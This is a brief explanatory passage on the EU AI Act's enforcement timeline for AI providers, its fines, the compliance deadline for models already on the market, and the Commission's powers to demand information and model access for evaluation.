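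The EU AI Act's duties for AI providers began on 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply, including all four that Ahmed and colleagues tested. Data-protection law also covers names and contact details.

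The Commission can also demand information from providers and, in some circumstances, access to a model to evaluate it. It could use these powers to compare a model's replies with the filter on and off.
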